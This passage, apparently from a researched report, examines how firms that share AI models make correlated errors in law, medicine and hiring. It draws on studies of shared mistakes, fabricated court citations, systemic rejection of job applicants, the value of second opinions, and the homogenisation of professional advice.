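Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who used models to rank job applicants. The employers did best when each used a recent model from a different company, even though these models ranked applicants more similarly than randomly chosen models did. In that simulation, the benefit of greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

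Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured ρ in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* by comparing repeated runs of four small open models on questions with two possible answers. The correlation averaged 0.68 between runs of the same model, so ten copies would count as about 1.4 independent forecasters. It averaged 0.40 between different models, and ten forecasters with that correlation would count as about 2.2. In a separate test, increasing the number of copies of one model from 5 to 40 left the effective number of independent forecasters between 1.4 and 1.5.

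Two firms that ask the same model the same question may get different answers, because models usually generate text partly at random. For one of the models, ρ between copies was 0.85 with less randomness and 0.54 with more.

Human review would lower these correlations too. If each professional independently misses half of the models' mistakes, ρ between firms is the correlation between their models' errors multiplied by 0.49. A correlation of 0.68 between models becomes 0.33 between firms, and 0.40 becomes 0.20. The 1,000 firms would then count as about 3 independent firms with one model and about 5 with different ones. These figures are rough because the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may make models' errors more alike than they would be on ordinary tax questions, and because the models were far smaller than those in leading legal products.

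A lower correlation doesn't guarantee fewer shared errors, because these also depend on how often each model is wrong. If two models have error rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both are wrong is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study how often two of 15 open models accept the same false claim. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairs from different model families had a lower ρ (0.26) than pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

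### Tests on law and medicine

There is less evidence on professional questions, but it points the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, without internet access or a legal database. The best model got 90.5% right and the worst 57.7%. Among models that got a question wrong, 87% on average chose the same wrong option. If that average includes questions that only one model missed, they raise it, because each counts as 100% agreement.

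Models of similar ability tended to give similar answers, whoever had made them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, answered more like Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the models were all wrong on only five of the 305 questions.

The hardest questions show several ways models can fail together. Fourteen of the 15 models missed a question about a 2024 ruling of Colombia's Constitutional Court. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to the ruling being too recent for the models' training data. Firms could make this kind of mistake together after any change in the law, as with the shortened appeal deadline described earlier. A product that looks up current law might avoid it. Other failures came from the test itself. Two questions concerned an official resolution that the models had not received. Fourteen models also missed a question about the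 penalty for correcting a tax return late, in which one answer option read "thirty percent (10%)". Only 22 of the 305 questions were about tax, so the study is weak evidence about accountants' work.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 written radiology questions. Across four panels of three models each, all three members chose the same wrong answer on an average of 5.9% of questions. The 34 models were wrong 26.5% of the time on average. If three models with that error rate erred independently, they would all be wrong on only 1.9% of questions, and would choose the same wrong answer even less often.

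The dangerous errors were concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 53% and 97% of models gave an answer that could have seriously harmed a patient. A hospital that tested a model on a random sample of cases could easily miss such questions, and so could every other hospital that used the same sample.

When the models received a short explanation by a clinician who knew the right answer, their average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, and potentially harmful errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. When they instead received extracts that a search had found in an online radiology reference, average accuracy rose only to 76.0%, and the panels' shared errors rose from 5.9% to 6.5%. The increase in shared errors is too small to prove much with 200 questions, but every model received the same extracts, so a misleading one could have misled them all. Law firms could face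 the same problem if their AI products use different models but search the same legal database.

### How much agreement to expect anyway

All these measurements need an independence baseline, the amount of agreement to expect if models or people reached their answers separately. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of baseline can determine the result. Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study, and Raghavan on the original hiring theorem, so this criticism comes from researchers within the field.

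The main concern is that models can err together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of a test's questions are easy, and any model gets them wrong 5% of the time. The other half are hard, and any model gets them wrong 55% of the time. Two models that had not influenced each other or learned from the same material would each be wrong on 30% of the test. Both would be wrong on about 15% of questions, compared with the 9% (0.3 × 0.3) predicted by a baseline that ignores difficulty. The correlation between their errors, ρ, would be 0.30.

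Jo and colleagues reanalysed the Helm and HuggingFace data with a method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. On both leaderboards, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared. Some pairs of models agreed slightly less than the new baseline predicted.

However, the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method treats the questions in it as hard and counts the shared error as part of the baseline. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors seemed almost unrelated, although models from one company probably have much in common. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as other companies' models were added to the analysis. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of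 agreement.

They therefore left open whether the Helm models form a monoculture. They concluded that some monoculture exists among the HuggingFace models, because those models grouped by developer rather than by the subjects they were good at.

One way around the problem is to judge difficulty from people's answers instead. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on questions that 100 people had also answered, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters, and their majority vote was less accurate than that of nine independent voters of the same ability would have been. On the main set of questions, difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of this shortfall. With finer difficulty bands and other question sets, it explained up to about a third.

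This only partly answers the objection, because a question that people find easy can be hard for every AI model. Whether to call that difficulty or monoculture is partly a matter of definition, and 500 wrong answers do the same harm to someone exposed to all 1,000 firms either way. The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy, because spreading firms across more models won't prevent the shared error if the question is hard for any model.

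The objection applies mainly to comparisons between different models. Firms that use the same model receive much the same mistakes, whatever baseline a researcher chooses. But a fair comparison also has to account for the correlated errors of professionals who don't use AI. Kohli estimated that ten people answering the same questions are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters, which implies a correlation (ρ) of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, compared with 0.77 for three leading chatbots.

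Suppose ρ among the 1,000 firms would be 0.1 without AI. They would then be equivalent to about ten independent firms, and the standard deviation would be about 44, compared with 4.4 if all 1,000 were independent. Adopting a shared model with the same average error rate would roughly double the standard deviation, from 44 to 98, whereas the comparison with fully independent firms suggests a 22-fold increase. The human figures come from forecasters and from people answering language questions, so the correlation among accountants or solicitors could be quite different.

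### Fabricated court citations

The best-documented AI errors in small law firms are citations of court cases that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has since collected court decisions about such material in a public database. It contained 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal AI vendor.

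Most of these cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Where lawyers are involved, they mostly come from small firms. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society published an analysis of 114 American cases in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. Of the law firms involved, 90% were solo practices or small firms. That doesn't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless, since most law firms are small.

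The total doesn't measure how often lawyers make this mistake, because Charlotin includes some cases where a court discussed suspected AI use without confirming it, and leaves out fake citations that no court decision connects with AI. The increase may reflect wider use of AI, closer checking by judges and opponents, or both. Specialist products don't remove the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions.

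Fabricated citations are hard to fit into the theory of shared error because many firms make the same kind of mistake, often with the same few models, but not at the same moment. One lawyer receives an invented case about an airline injury, another receives one about a lease, and they file in different courts in different months. In terms of the 1,000-firm example, using AI has raised every firm's error rate, but whether one firm files a fake case on a given day has little to do with whether another does. This produces a steady flow of separate incidents rather than 500 wrong answers to one question. The database is therefore strong evidence that AI errors get past professionals' checks, but it does little to show that those errors are correlated.

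Fabricated citations are also unusually easy to detect, because a careful professional or the opposing lawyer can look up the case and find that it doesn't exist. If a model instead misreads a real judgment in the same way for every firm that asks about it, the error is harder to notice. The citation is genuine, the misreading looks like ordinary legal argument, and the opposing lawyer may have received the same reading from the same model. No one would have an obvious reason to report the error to Charlotin, so his database would tend to miss the kind of error that firms are most likely to share. Researchers could search unrelated filings for the same unusual misstatement of a real case and check whether it became more common after a particular model came out.

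## What a second opinion is worth when firms share a vendor

A client who doubts a solicitor's advice can ask another solicitor, and a patient can ask another doctor. A second opinion protects them because two professionals seldom make the same mistake about the same case. If both rely on the same AI model, the second may repeat the first one's mistake, and the client or patient will probably take their agreement as confirmation.

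In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, a shared model is wrong on 4% of questions and professionals miss half of its mistakes, so each firm gives wrong advice 2% of the time. Suppose a client gets wrong advice from one firm and takes the same question to another. The model is wrong on this question, so the second firm has a 50% chance of giving the same wrong advice. If the firms' errors were independent, the chance would be 2%.

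Agreement between two firms is also less reassuring when they share a model. Suppose that all firms that get a question wrong give the same wrong answer. Two independent firms that agree are then wrong about once in 2,400 times, compared with about once in 98 for two firms that share the model. A single opinion is wrong once in 50 times, so a second opinion from a firm with the same model roughly halves the client's risk instead of nearly removing it.

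### Measuring who fails everywhere

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) points out that changing doctors or banks is a kind of informal redress. It works when one system has failed a person, but not when every system does. The extreme case is systemic rejection, in which every organisation a person applies to turns them down.

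An average error rate can't show how often this happens. Toups and colleagues imagine three companies considering the same ten excellent candidates, with each company wrongly rejecting two, an error rate of 20%. If they all reject the same two people, those two have no chance of a job. If each rejects a different two, all ten candidates would still be accepted by at least two companies.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of this overlap, which they call outcome homogenization. It divides the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the decisions were independent. With *k* firms whose rejection rates are *f*₁ to *f*ₖ:

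outcome homogenization = (share of people whom all *k* firms reject) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)

A ratio of 1 is what independent decisions would produce, and a higher ratio means that rejections fall on the same people more often than chance would predict. In the example, independent companies would all reject a given candidate 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they all reject the same two candidates out of ten, the observed share is 20% and the ratio is 25. If their rejections don't overlap, the ratio is 0.

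The ratio adjusts for the overlap expected by chance, which is larger when firms reject many people. It doesn't measure how many people are affected, and its maximum depends on the rejection rate. Two firms that each reject half of their applicants can't have a ratio above 2, while two that each reject 1% can reach 100. The ratio therefore needs to be read alongside the share of people rejected by every firm.

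In the 2022 experiments, models trained on the same data were consistently more likely to fail the same people. The results for shared foundation models were mixed, because the overlap depended on how the researchers had adapted the model to each task. Two vendors that build on one model in different ways might therefore fail different clients. But the experiments used early models that the researchers trained further for each task, whereas a legal product may add little more than instructions and documents to the model.

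Toups and colleagues then examined commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of a text. On all 11 datasets, the three competing systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Improving one system did little to reduce these shared failures. Both rivals also failed on 27% of the cases that a system could have improved on, but those cases made up only 10% of its gains. Most of the benefit went to people who could already have got a correct result from a rival.

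### Four million job applications

The best evidence from real decisions comes from recruitment. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. They track each applicant across employers, which earlier studies of hiring software could not do.

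Applicants to pymetrics played 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as attention to risk, processing speed and trust. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and the researchers counted these as rejections because employers were unlikely to look at them further.

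Forty-two models served more than one company. Anyone who applied to two companies through the same model received the same score twice, but very few applicants did. Most of the overlap in the data was therefore between different models from one vendor. These models had much in common because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of those who applied to four would have received none. That estimate is a rough guide because rejection rates varied between positions, but the researchers' baseline allows for this variation, and the observed rates exceeded that baseline for every number of applications.

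The 4% figure rests on few people. Only 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions, so it represents about 21 of them. Still, even if every position had rejected half of its applicants, independent decisions would have left fewer than one of the 522, on average, rejected by all ten. The 10% figure is much firmer, since 35,712 people applied to four positions.

Some of the excess may come from who keeps applying. People who find a job stop looking, so those with ten applications probably include many whom employers had already turned down. In a simulation that avoids this problem, the researchers had pymetrics score 939 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models, whether or not they had applied for those jobs. Every applicant passed at least 52 models, but people don't apply for every job. When the simulated applicants chose at random from positions related to those they had really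 applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by every employer below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

### The comparison with ordinary hiring

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether employers normally reject the same people by reanalysing an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters. Between 2019 and 2021, the economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and recorded which applicants the employers contacted. Of the applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard from nobody, compared with the 33.3% expected if employers decided independently. With ten applications, the figures were 3.2% and 6.4%. Across all application counts, the results fitted independence well.

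Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, takes this contrast as a sign that market concentration matters. That is plausible, but differences between the two sets of applicants could explain much of the contrast. The economists designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants vary in ability, and separate employers who judged them well would often reject the same weak ones. The pymetrics data contain no independent measure of ability, so they can't show how much of the overlap was error.

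A better comparison would follow real applicants of similar ability through employers that share a vendor and employers that use different ones. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that the paper contains "no causal evidence". The paper shows that rejections coincided among one vendor's clients, but not that they would have coincided less if those employers had used different vendors.

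### Racial disparities

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. None of these gaps was large enough to breach the "four-fifths rule", under which American regulators may investigate if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. But the rule applies to individual jobs, and opposite biases in different jobs can cancel out in a vendor's average.

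When positions were assessed individually, 10.6% breached the rule for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people, respectively. Stanford HAI reports that about 40,000 more applications from these two groups would have gone forward if the models had recommended both at the same rate as the most successful group. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the true number may be higher.

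A single employer with its own biased model could produce the same disparity, so these figures alone are not evidence of harm from monoculture. But a shared vendor can repeat the disparity at many employers, and a reassuring audit of its combined results can mislead all of them. Small firms that rely on a vendor's overall accuracy figures can be misled in a similar way if the product performs poorly on one kind of client or case.

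The study has other limits as a guide to professional advice. The data end in 2022, and the models scored games instead of reading or writing text. More than half of the employers earned at least $5 billion a year. The records include the recommendations but not who was hired. A second solicitor normally hears the client's story afresh, whereas pymetrics reused the same game results. Two legal opinions should therefore be less alike than two pymetrics scores, unless the second solicitor starts from the first one's file.

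### When the number of places is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture does not shut more people out of work. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten candidates will be left without a job whether employers use one algorithm or 90. A shared algorithm changes who those ten are, not how many. Rejection by one employer also doesn't guarantee rejection by the next, because the candidate ranked second moves to the top of the list once the first has been hired.

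They also deny that monoculture is generally more likely to exclude a whole social group. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, sharing a single algorithm is certain to exclude a group, while using a mixture might not. But if no algorithm is that biased, sharing one can't exclude a whole group, while a mixture still could by chance. They think neither assumption is obviously more realistic.

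The pymetrics study counts people who failed a screening stage, not people who ended up without work, so it doesn't refute this argument. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that passing a screen has much value to someone who doesn't get the job. If the employers filled all their vacancies, other applicants took the places of those pymetrics rejected. The total number of jobs would be the same, but someone rejected by many employers in a row could still be out of work for longer.

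The argument depends on the number of places being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed mark, more people would be hired with separate algorithms than with a shared one. They set this case aside for employment because it assumes that using different algorithms creates jobs. They also mention film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor, and leave medicine to future work.

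### Clients, claims and diagnoses

Some professional services have a fixed number of places. A GP practice with room for 50 more patients will fill its list whichever patients it accepts, and a litigation fund will usually spend its budget. If a shared model leads these organisations to refuse one person, someone else gets the place or the funding.

A firm that takes no-win, no-fee cases may instead accept any claim that seems likely enough to succeed. Suppose 1,000 people with sound claims and 1,000 with hopeless ones each approach three such firms. Every firm wrongly refuses 10% of the sound claims and wrongly accepts 10% of the hopeless ones. The totals depend on how far the firms' mistakes overlap:

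| How the firms decide | Sound claims that all three refuse | Hopeless claims that at least one accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 271 |
| With a shared model that errs on 20% of claims, half of whose errors each firm corrects | 25 | 175 |
| With a shared model that errs on 10% of claims, which every firm follows | 100 | 100 |

No individual firm's error rate changes, but the number of people with sound claims and no lawyer rises from one to as many as 100. Hedden and Raghavan's argument doesn't rule this out, because refusing one sound claim doesn't lead a firm to accept another. One benefit of a shared model is that people with hopeless claims are less likely to find a firm that accepts them. When firms judge independently, someone with a hopeless claim who asks enough of them will often find one that says yes, which harms both the firm and the person on the other side.

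It is not always clear whether the number of cases a firm can take is fixed. A sole practitioner with a full diary can't take on every good case, so wrongly refusing one claim may free time for another client. Over a longer period, the practitioner could hire help and accept both.

The argument applies least well to advice and diagnosis because, like the accountants' tax answers, they aren't scarce. If every solicitor tells a client that a good claim is hopeless, no other client gains a good claim as a result.

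A shared model may nevertheless help most clients. Suppose professionals working without AI are wrong 3% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.1, while those who share a model are wrong 2% of the time. A client who asks only one professional is better off with the shared model. A client who asks two, and can find the right answer if they disagree, is worse off, because both are wrong 1% of the time with the shared model and only about 0.4% without it. Overall, fewer clients are misled with the shared model unless more than about 62% of them seek a second opinion. But those who do may have the most at stake, such as patients considering major surgery.

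### Evidence from medicine

Doctors' errors overlap even without AI. Toups and colleagues compared two specialist dermatologists with two AI models on 656 images of biopsied skin lesions. In each pair, both members erred on the same image more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and the overlap was greater between the dermatologists. On images that both dermatologists got right, the models erred together about as often as expected for independent errors, which suggests that some of the models' overlap came from difficult cases.

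The overlap between the models' errors also varied with skin tone. Both models failed 8.2 percentage points more often on the darkest skin than they would have if their errors had been independent, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. A second model would therefore have been least useful to patients with dark skin. The overlap between the dermatologists' errors did not differ significantly by skin tone.

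*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing professionals who share one tool. Thirteen American doctors each examined 750 fetal ultrasound images twice, once alone and once with the same AI, at least 28 days apart. Agreement among the doctors rose from 0.26 without the AI to 0.72 with it, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. They followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and 76% of those where it raised a false alarm.

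So a second doctor using the same AI would often repeat its mistake. But even if the second doctor had added nothing, patients would still have been better off than with two unassisted opinions. Doctors working alone missed 45.8% of the abnormalities, so two of them would both have missed about 21% if their errors were independent. A single doctor with the AI missed 11.5%, and false alarms fell as well.

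The test probably exaggerates that gain. The doctors saw single still images instead of full scans, and nobody told them which eight abnormalities counted, while the AI's display pointed to the relevant ones. The AI's maker, Sonio, also took part in the study.

Doctors don't always follow a shared tool. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, an AI made radiologists agree more, but on the 86 occasions when at least five of them disagreed with it, they were right 76 times. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, found only small increases in agreement, none statistically significant. The value of a second opinion therefore depends on how readily professionals overrule the particular tool they share.

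The order in which people and models give their views also matters. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* describes a trial in which a language model and a doctor diagnosed the same cases. In a sample of 58, the model gave all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but 3% when it answered first. A solicitor who pastes another firm's letter into a model and asks whether the letter is right may therefore get an answer biased towards agreeing with it, even if the other firm never used AI.

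Doctors who learned from the same AI may still share errors when they work without it. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Those who had AI help during training became more accurate, but made more shared errors than those who had it only while doing the task. In a second experiment, however, novices who had used AI on earlier cases made fewer shared errors when they later worked without it.

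### How to test second opinions directly

None of these studies followed patients or clients from one independent practice to another. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* reports that nobody has published even the simpler comparison it recommends, in which a hospital counts how often its doctors and a model fail on the same cases. No comparable study of lawyers or accountants appears to exist either.

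A direct test would send the same matters, each with a known answer, to pairs of firms. Some pairs would share a model, some would use different models and some would use none. Researchers would count how often the second firm repeated the first firm's errors. With 1,000 matters and a 2% error rate, the first firm would make about 20 errors. As in the earlier example, a second firm that shared its model would repeat about ten of them. If the correlation between the firms' errors were 0.1, the second firm would repeat two or three.

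The same design could test refusals. Researchers could remove the names from old claims that succeeded in court, ask firms whether they would take them on, and count the claims that every firm refused. Including claims that failed would show whether the firms also rejected more of the hopeless ones.

A gap as wide as ten against two or three would be fairly easy to detect, but detecting a smaller one would take far more cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* gives the example of a hospital that will accept a model only if it is confident that the model and the doctors fail together less than 1.2 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. With the error rates in that example, a model whose errors really were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000.

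## Whether shared models make professional judgment more alike

Many professional questions have more than one defensible answer. A solicitor can advise a client to settle or sue, and a doctor can operate or wait. Firms that share a model may start giving the same advice on such questions even when none of them makes a mistake.

Professionals' work can become alike in its wording, the options it considers, and its conclusions. Suppose two solicitors each advise a tenant whose landlord won't repair a leaking roof. Their letters may use the same phrases, both may consider a court claim and a complaint to the council but overlook mediation, or both may advise the tenant to sue. Shared phrases do little harm if each solicitor thought the case through separately, and letters can omit the same option even when they have no phrases in common.

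### How a model's answers narrow

Developers first train a model to predict text from a large collection of documents, which produces a "base" model. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. This makes the model far more useful, but if raters tend to prefer the conventional answer, the model can learn to give it nearly every time. Suppose a base model suggests mediation in 20% of its answers about a business dispute, and the post-trained version does so in 2%. If 1,000 firms each ask once, about 200 will see the suggestion if they use the base model, and about 20 if they use the post-trained one.

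Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, measured how post-training affects the variety of answers from eight families of open models. They asked base and post-trained versions for the best or most promising solution to climate change, using 64 wordings 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. Post-training made the answers less varied. Renewable energy came up much more often, while social and political change and alternative economic systems came up less. The odds that a large post-trained model would mention renewable energy were about 45 times those for a small base model. For example, if 20% of the small base model's answers mentioned it, about 92% of the large post-trained model's would.

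The same thing happened with questions about poverty and homelessness. Post-training made universal basic income and retraining more common suggestions, and reform of landlords or pensions less common.

It is harder to say whether anything valuable disappeared. A human expert asked for the single best solution might also give the same answer every time, and counting topics doesn't show which suggestions are good. Peter and colleagues argue from earlier climate research that the loss matters, because social changes often cut emissions faster and more cheaply than technology alone. Models recovered some of the variety when they brainstormed first, and a model specialised in climate questions lost less of it.

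Different companies' models can also converge on similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. Each answer was converted into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the lists were scored for similarity, with 1 for a perfect match. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

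Much of the apparent convergence in those scores comes from answering the same question in a similar format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline, comparing answers that responded to the same request with plainly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared question and format don't explain all of the convergence.

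Neither team knows how varied people's answers would have been. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of them. They also found that rewording a request reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

Shared models could also narrow how lawyers prepare for court. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) tested models that simulate the questions of US Supreme Court justices, a cheap way to rehearse for a lawyer without colleagues to practise on. The models' questions seemed realistic but covered too few types. Lawyers who rehearsed only with the same tool might all be unprepared for the same questions.

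Models can produce more variety when the task or the product encourages it. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents data that 73 human teams had already analysed, on whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Over 20 runs each, OpenAI's Codex used methods about as varied as the human teams', and Anthropic's Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports a small experiment in which people who received ideas from deliberately varied AI personas wrote stories at least as varied as those of people working alone. An application vendor could build similar variation into its product without asking its customers to do anything.

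### From first draft to finished work

A model's narrow range of answers reaches clients only if professionals adopt it. This can happen in four steps:

1. The model writes a first draft, which contains the options it most often suggests.
2. The professional reads the draft before forming a view, and it becomes an anchor, a starting point that pulls later judgment towards it.
3. The professional corrects obvious mistakes and improves the style, but leaves the structure and the choice of options alone.
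4. The firm saves the document as a template or files it in court, where other lawyers can copy it and developers may collect it as training data.

Some experimental evidence supports the second step. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI answer with citations and let them change their answers. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

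The numbers are small and the doctors judged the citations themselves, so the experiment doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds. It may also understate anchoring in ordinary practice, because each doctor had already committed to an answer, whereas a solicitor who starts from an AI draft may have no earlier view.

Anchoring did not appear in the randomised trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. Doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot were almost impossible to tell apart, and their diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The doctors could still question and examine their patients, which gave them information that the chatbot had not selected.

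How a firm arranges its work may matter as much as which model it uses. Trainee GPs in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, typically formed their own ideas first and then used AI to look for what they had missed, and a model used that way can add options. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* warns that tools built into medical records offer recommendations before the clinician has had to describe the problem. Similarly, a solicitor who opens a document and finds a suggested paragraph has received a recommendation before having to describe the problem.

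Using AI early doesn't necessarily weaken understanding. In a trial with about 100 law students, described in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, those who used AI at the start understood the law no less well later. That result doesn't show whether the students' arguments became more alike.

### What changes in finished writing

The evidence that AI makes wording more alike is fairly strong. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and asked three models to rewrite thousands of them. Rewriting cut the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). But 87% of the rewritten texts kept almost exactly the same meaning. A lawyer who only asks a model to polish a finished letter probably risks losing little beyond personal style.

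Relying heavily on a model may also change what people argue. A blog post quoting NBC News, *AI is changing the style and substance of human writing, study finds*, describes research in which heavy users' answers differed significantly in meaning from those of people who used AI lightly or not at all. *Impersonal Statements*, a study of American college admissions essays, found that their content had become more alike even though their vocabulary was varied. A firm that checked its documents only for repeated phrases would miss this convergence.

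The effects in everyday use look modest so far. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that after one petition website added an AI writing tool in some countries, petitions there became more alike by about 0.05 on a scale from -1 to 1. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) measured the share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper at a large computing conference. This share rose from about 0.39% in the 2010s to between 0.42% and 0.45% in 2021–2025. But the rise began before ChatGPT existed, and the share was back at 0.39% in 2026, when AI use was probably at its highest.

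The fourth step, reuse, has the least direct evidence. Peter and colleagues cite several studies in which models lost variety after training on other models' output. Legal documents could also carry a model's tendencies forward without retraining, because courts follow earlier judgments. An article on the Canadian legal website Slaw argues that the risk is far greater when a judge lets AI draft a decision than when the judge relies on AI less. Once such a decision becomes a precedent, even lawyers who never use AI have to follow it or argue against it.

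### Similar conclusions in law and medicine

In some legal tests, a model reaches the same conclusion almost regardless of the facts. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) had GPT-3.5 write more than 140,000 memos from 20 police reports on shoplifting and drug offences. It systematically recommended prosecution, even when they asked it to write for the defence or added clear constitutional violations by the police. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so newer models may not lean towards prosecution at all. But if a model does lean one way, every office that uses it gets advice with the same leaning.

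Models can also share a leaning toward the textbook answer. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) summarises experiments in which leading models tended to follow the law and disregard other considerations, which made them resemble law students more than professional judges. Some lawyers would welcome the consistency, while others would see a loss of the discretion that lets a judge avoid a harsh result.

Doctors often disagree about what to do even when they agree on the diagnosis. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared how 25 doctors, mostly from American academic hospitals, and 12 models responded to 50 ethical dilemmas. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable treatments that served different values, such as respecting a patient's wishes and preventing harm. In 24 cases, no more than 70% of doctors chose the same option. Yet in 82%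 of cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. It was no less consistent on the cases that divided doctors most.

As a group, however, the 12 models' priorities varied about as much as the doctors' did. Patients would therefore lose that variety mainly if their doctors all used the same model. By contrast, even models from different companies often make the same factual errors, as described earlier.

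*Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* also found wide differences between models. On four difficult hospital decisions, the models agreed about as often as they would by chance. But individual models were less consistent than in the study by Chandak and colleagues, changing their recommendation up to 40% of the time when asked again. Four cases are too few to explain why consistency differed between the two studies.

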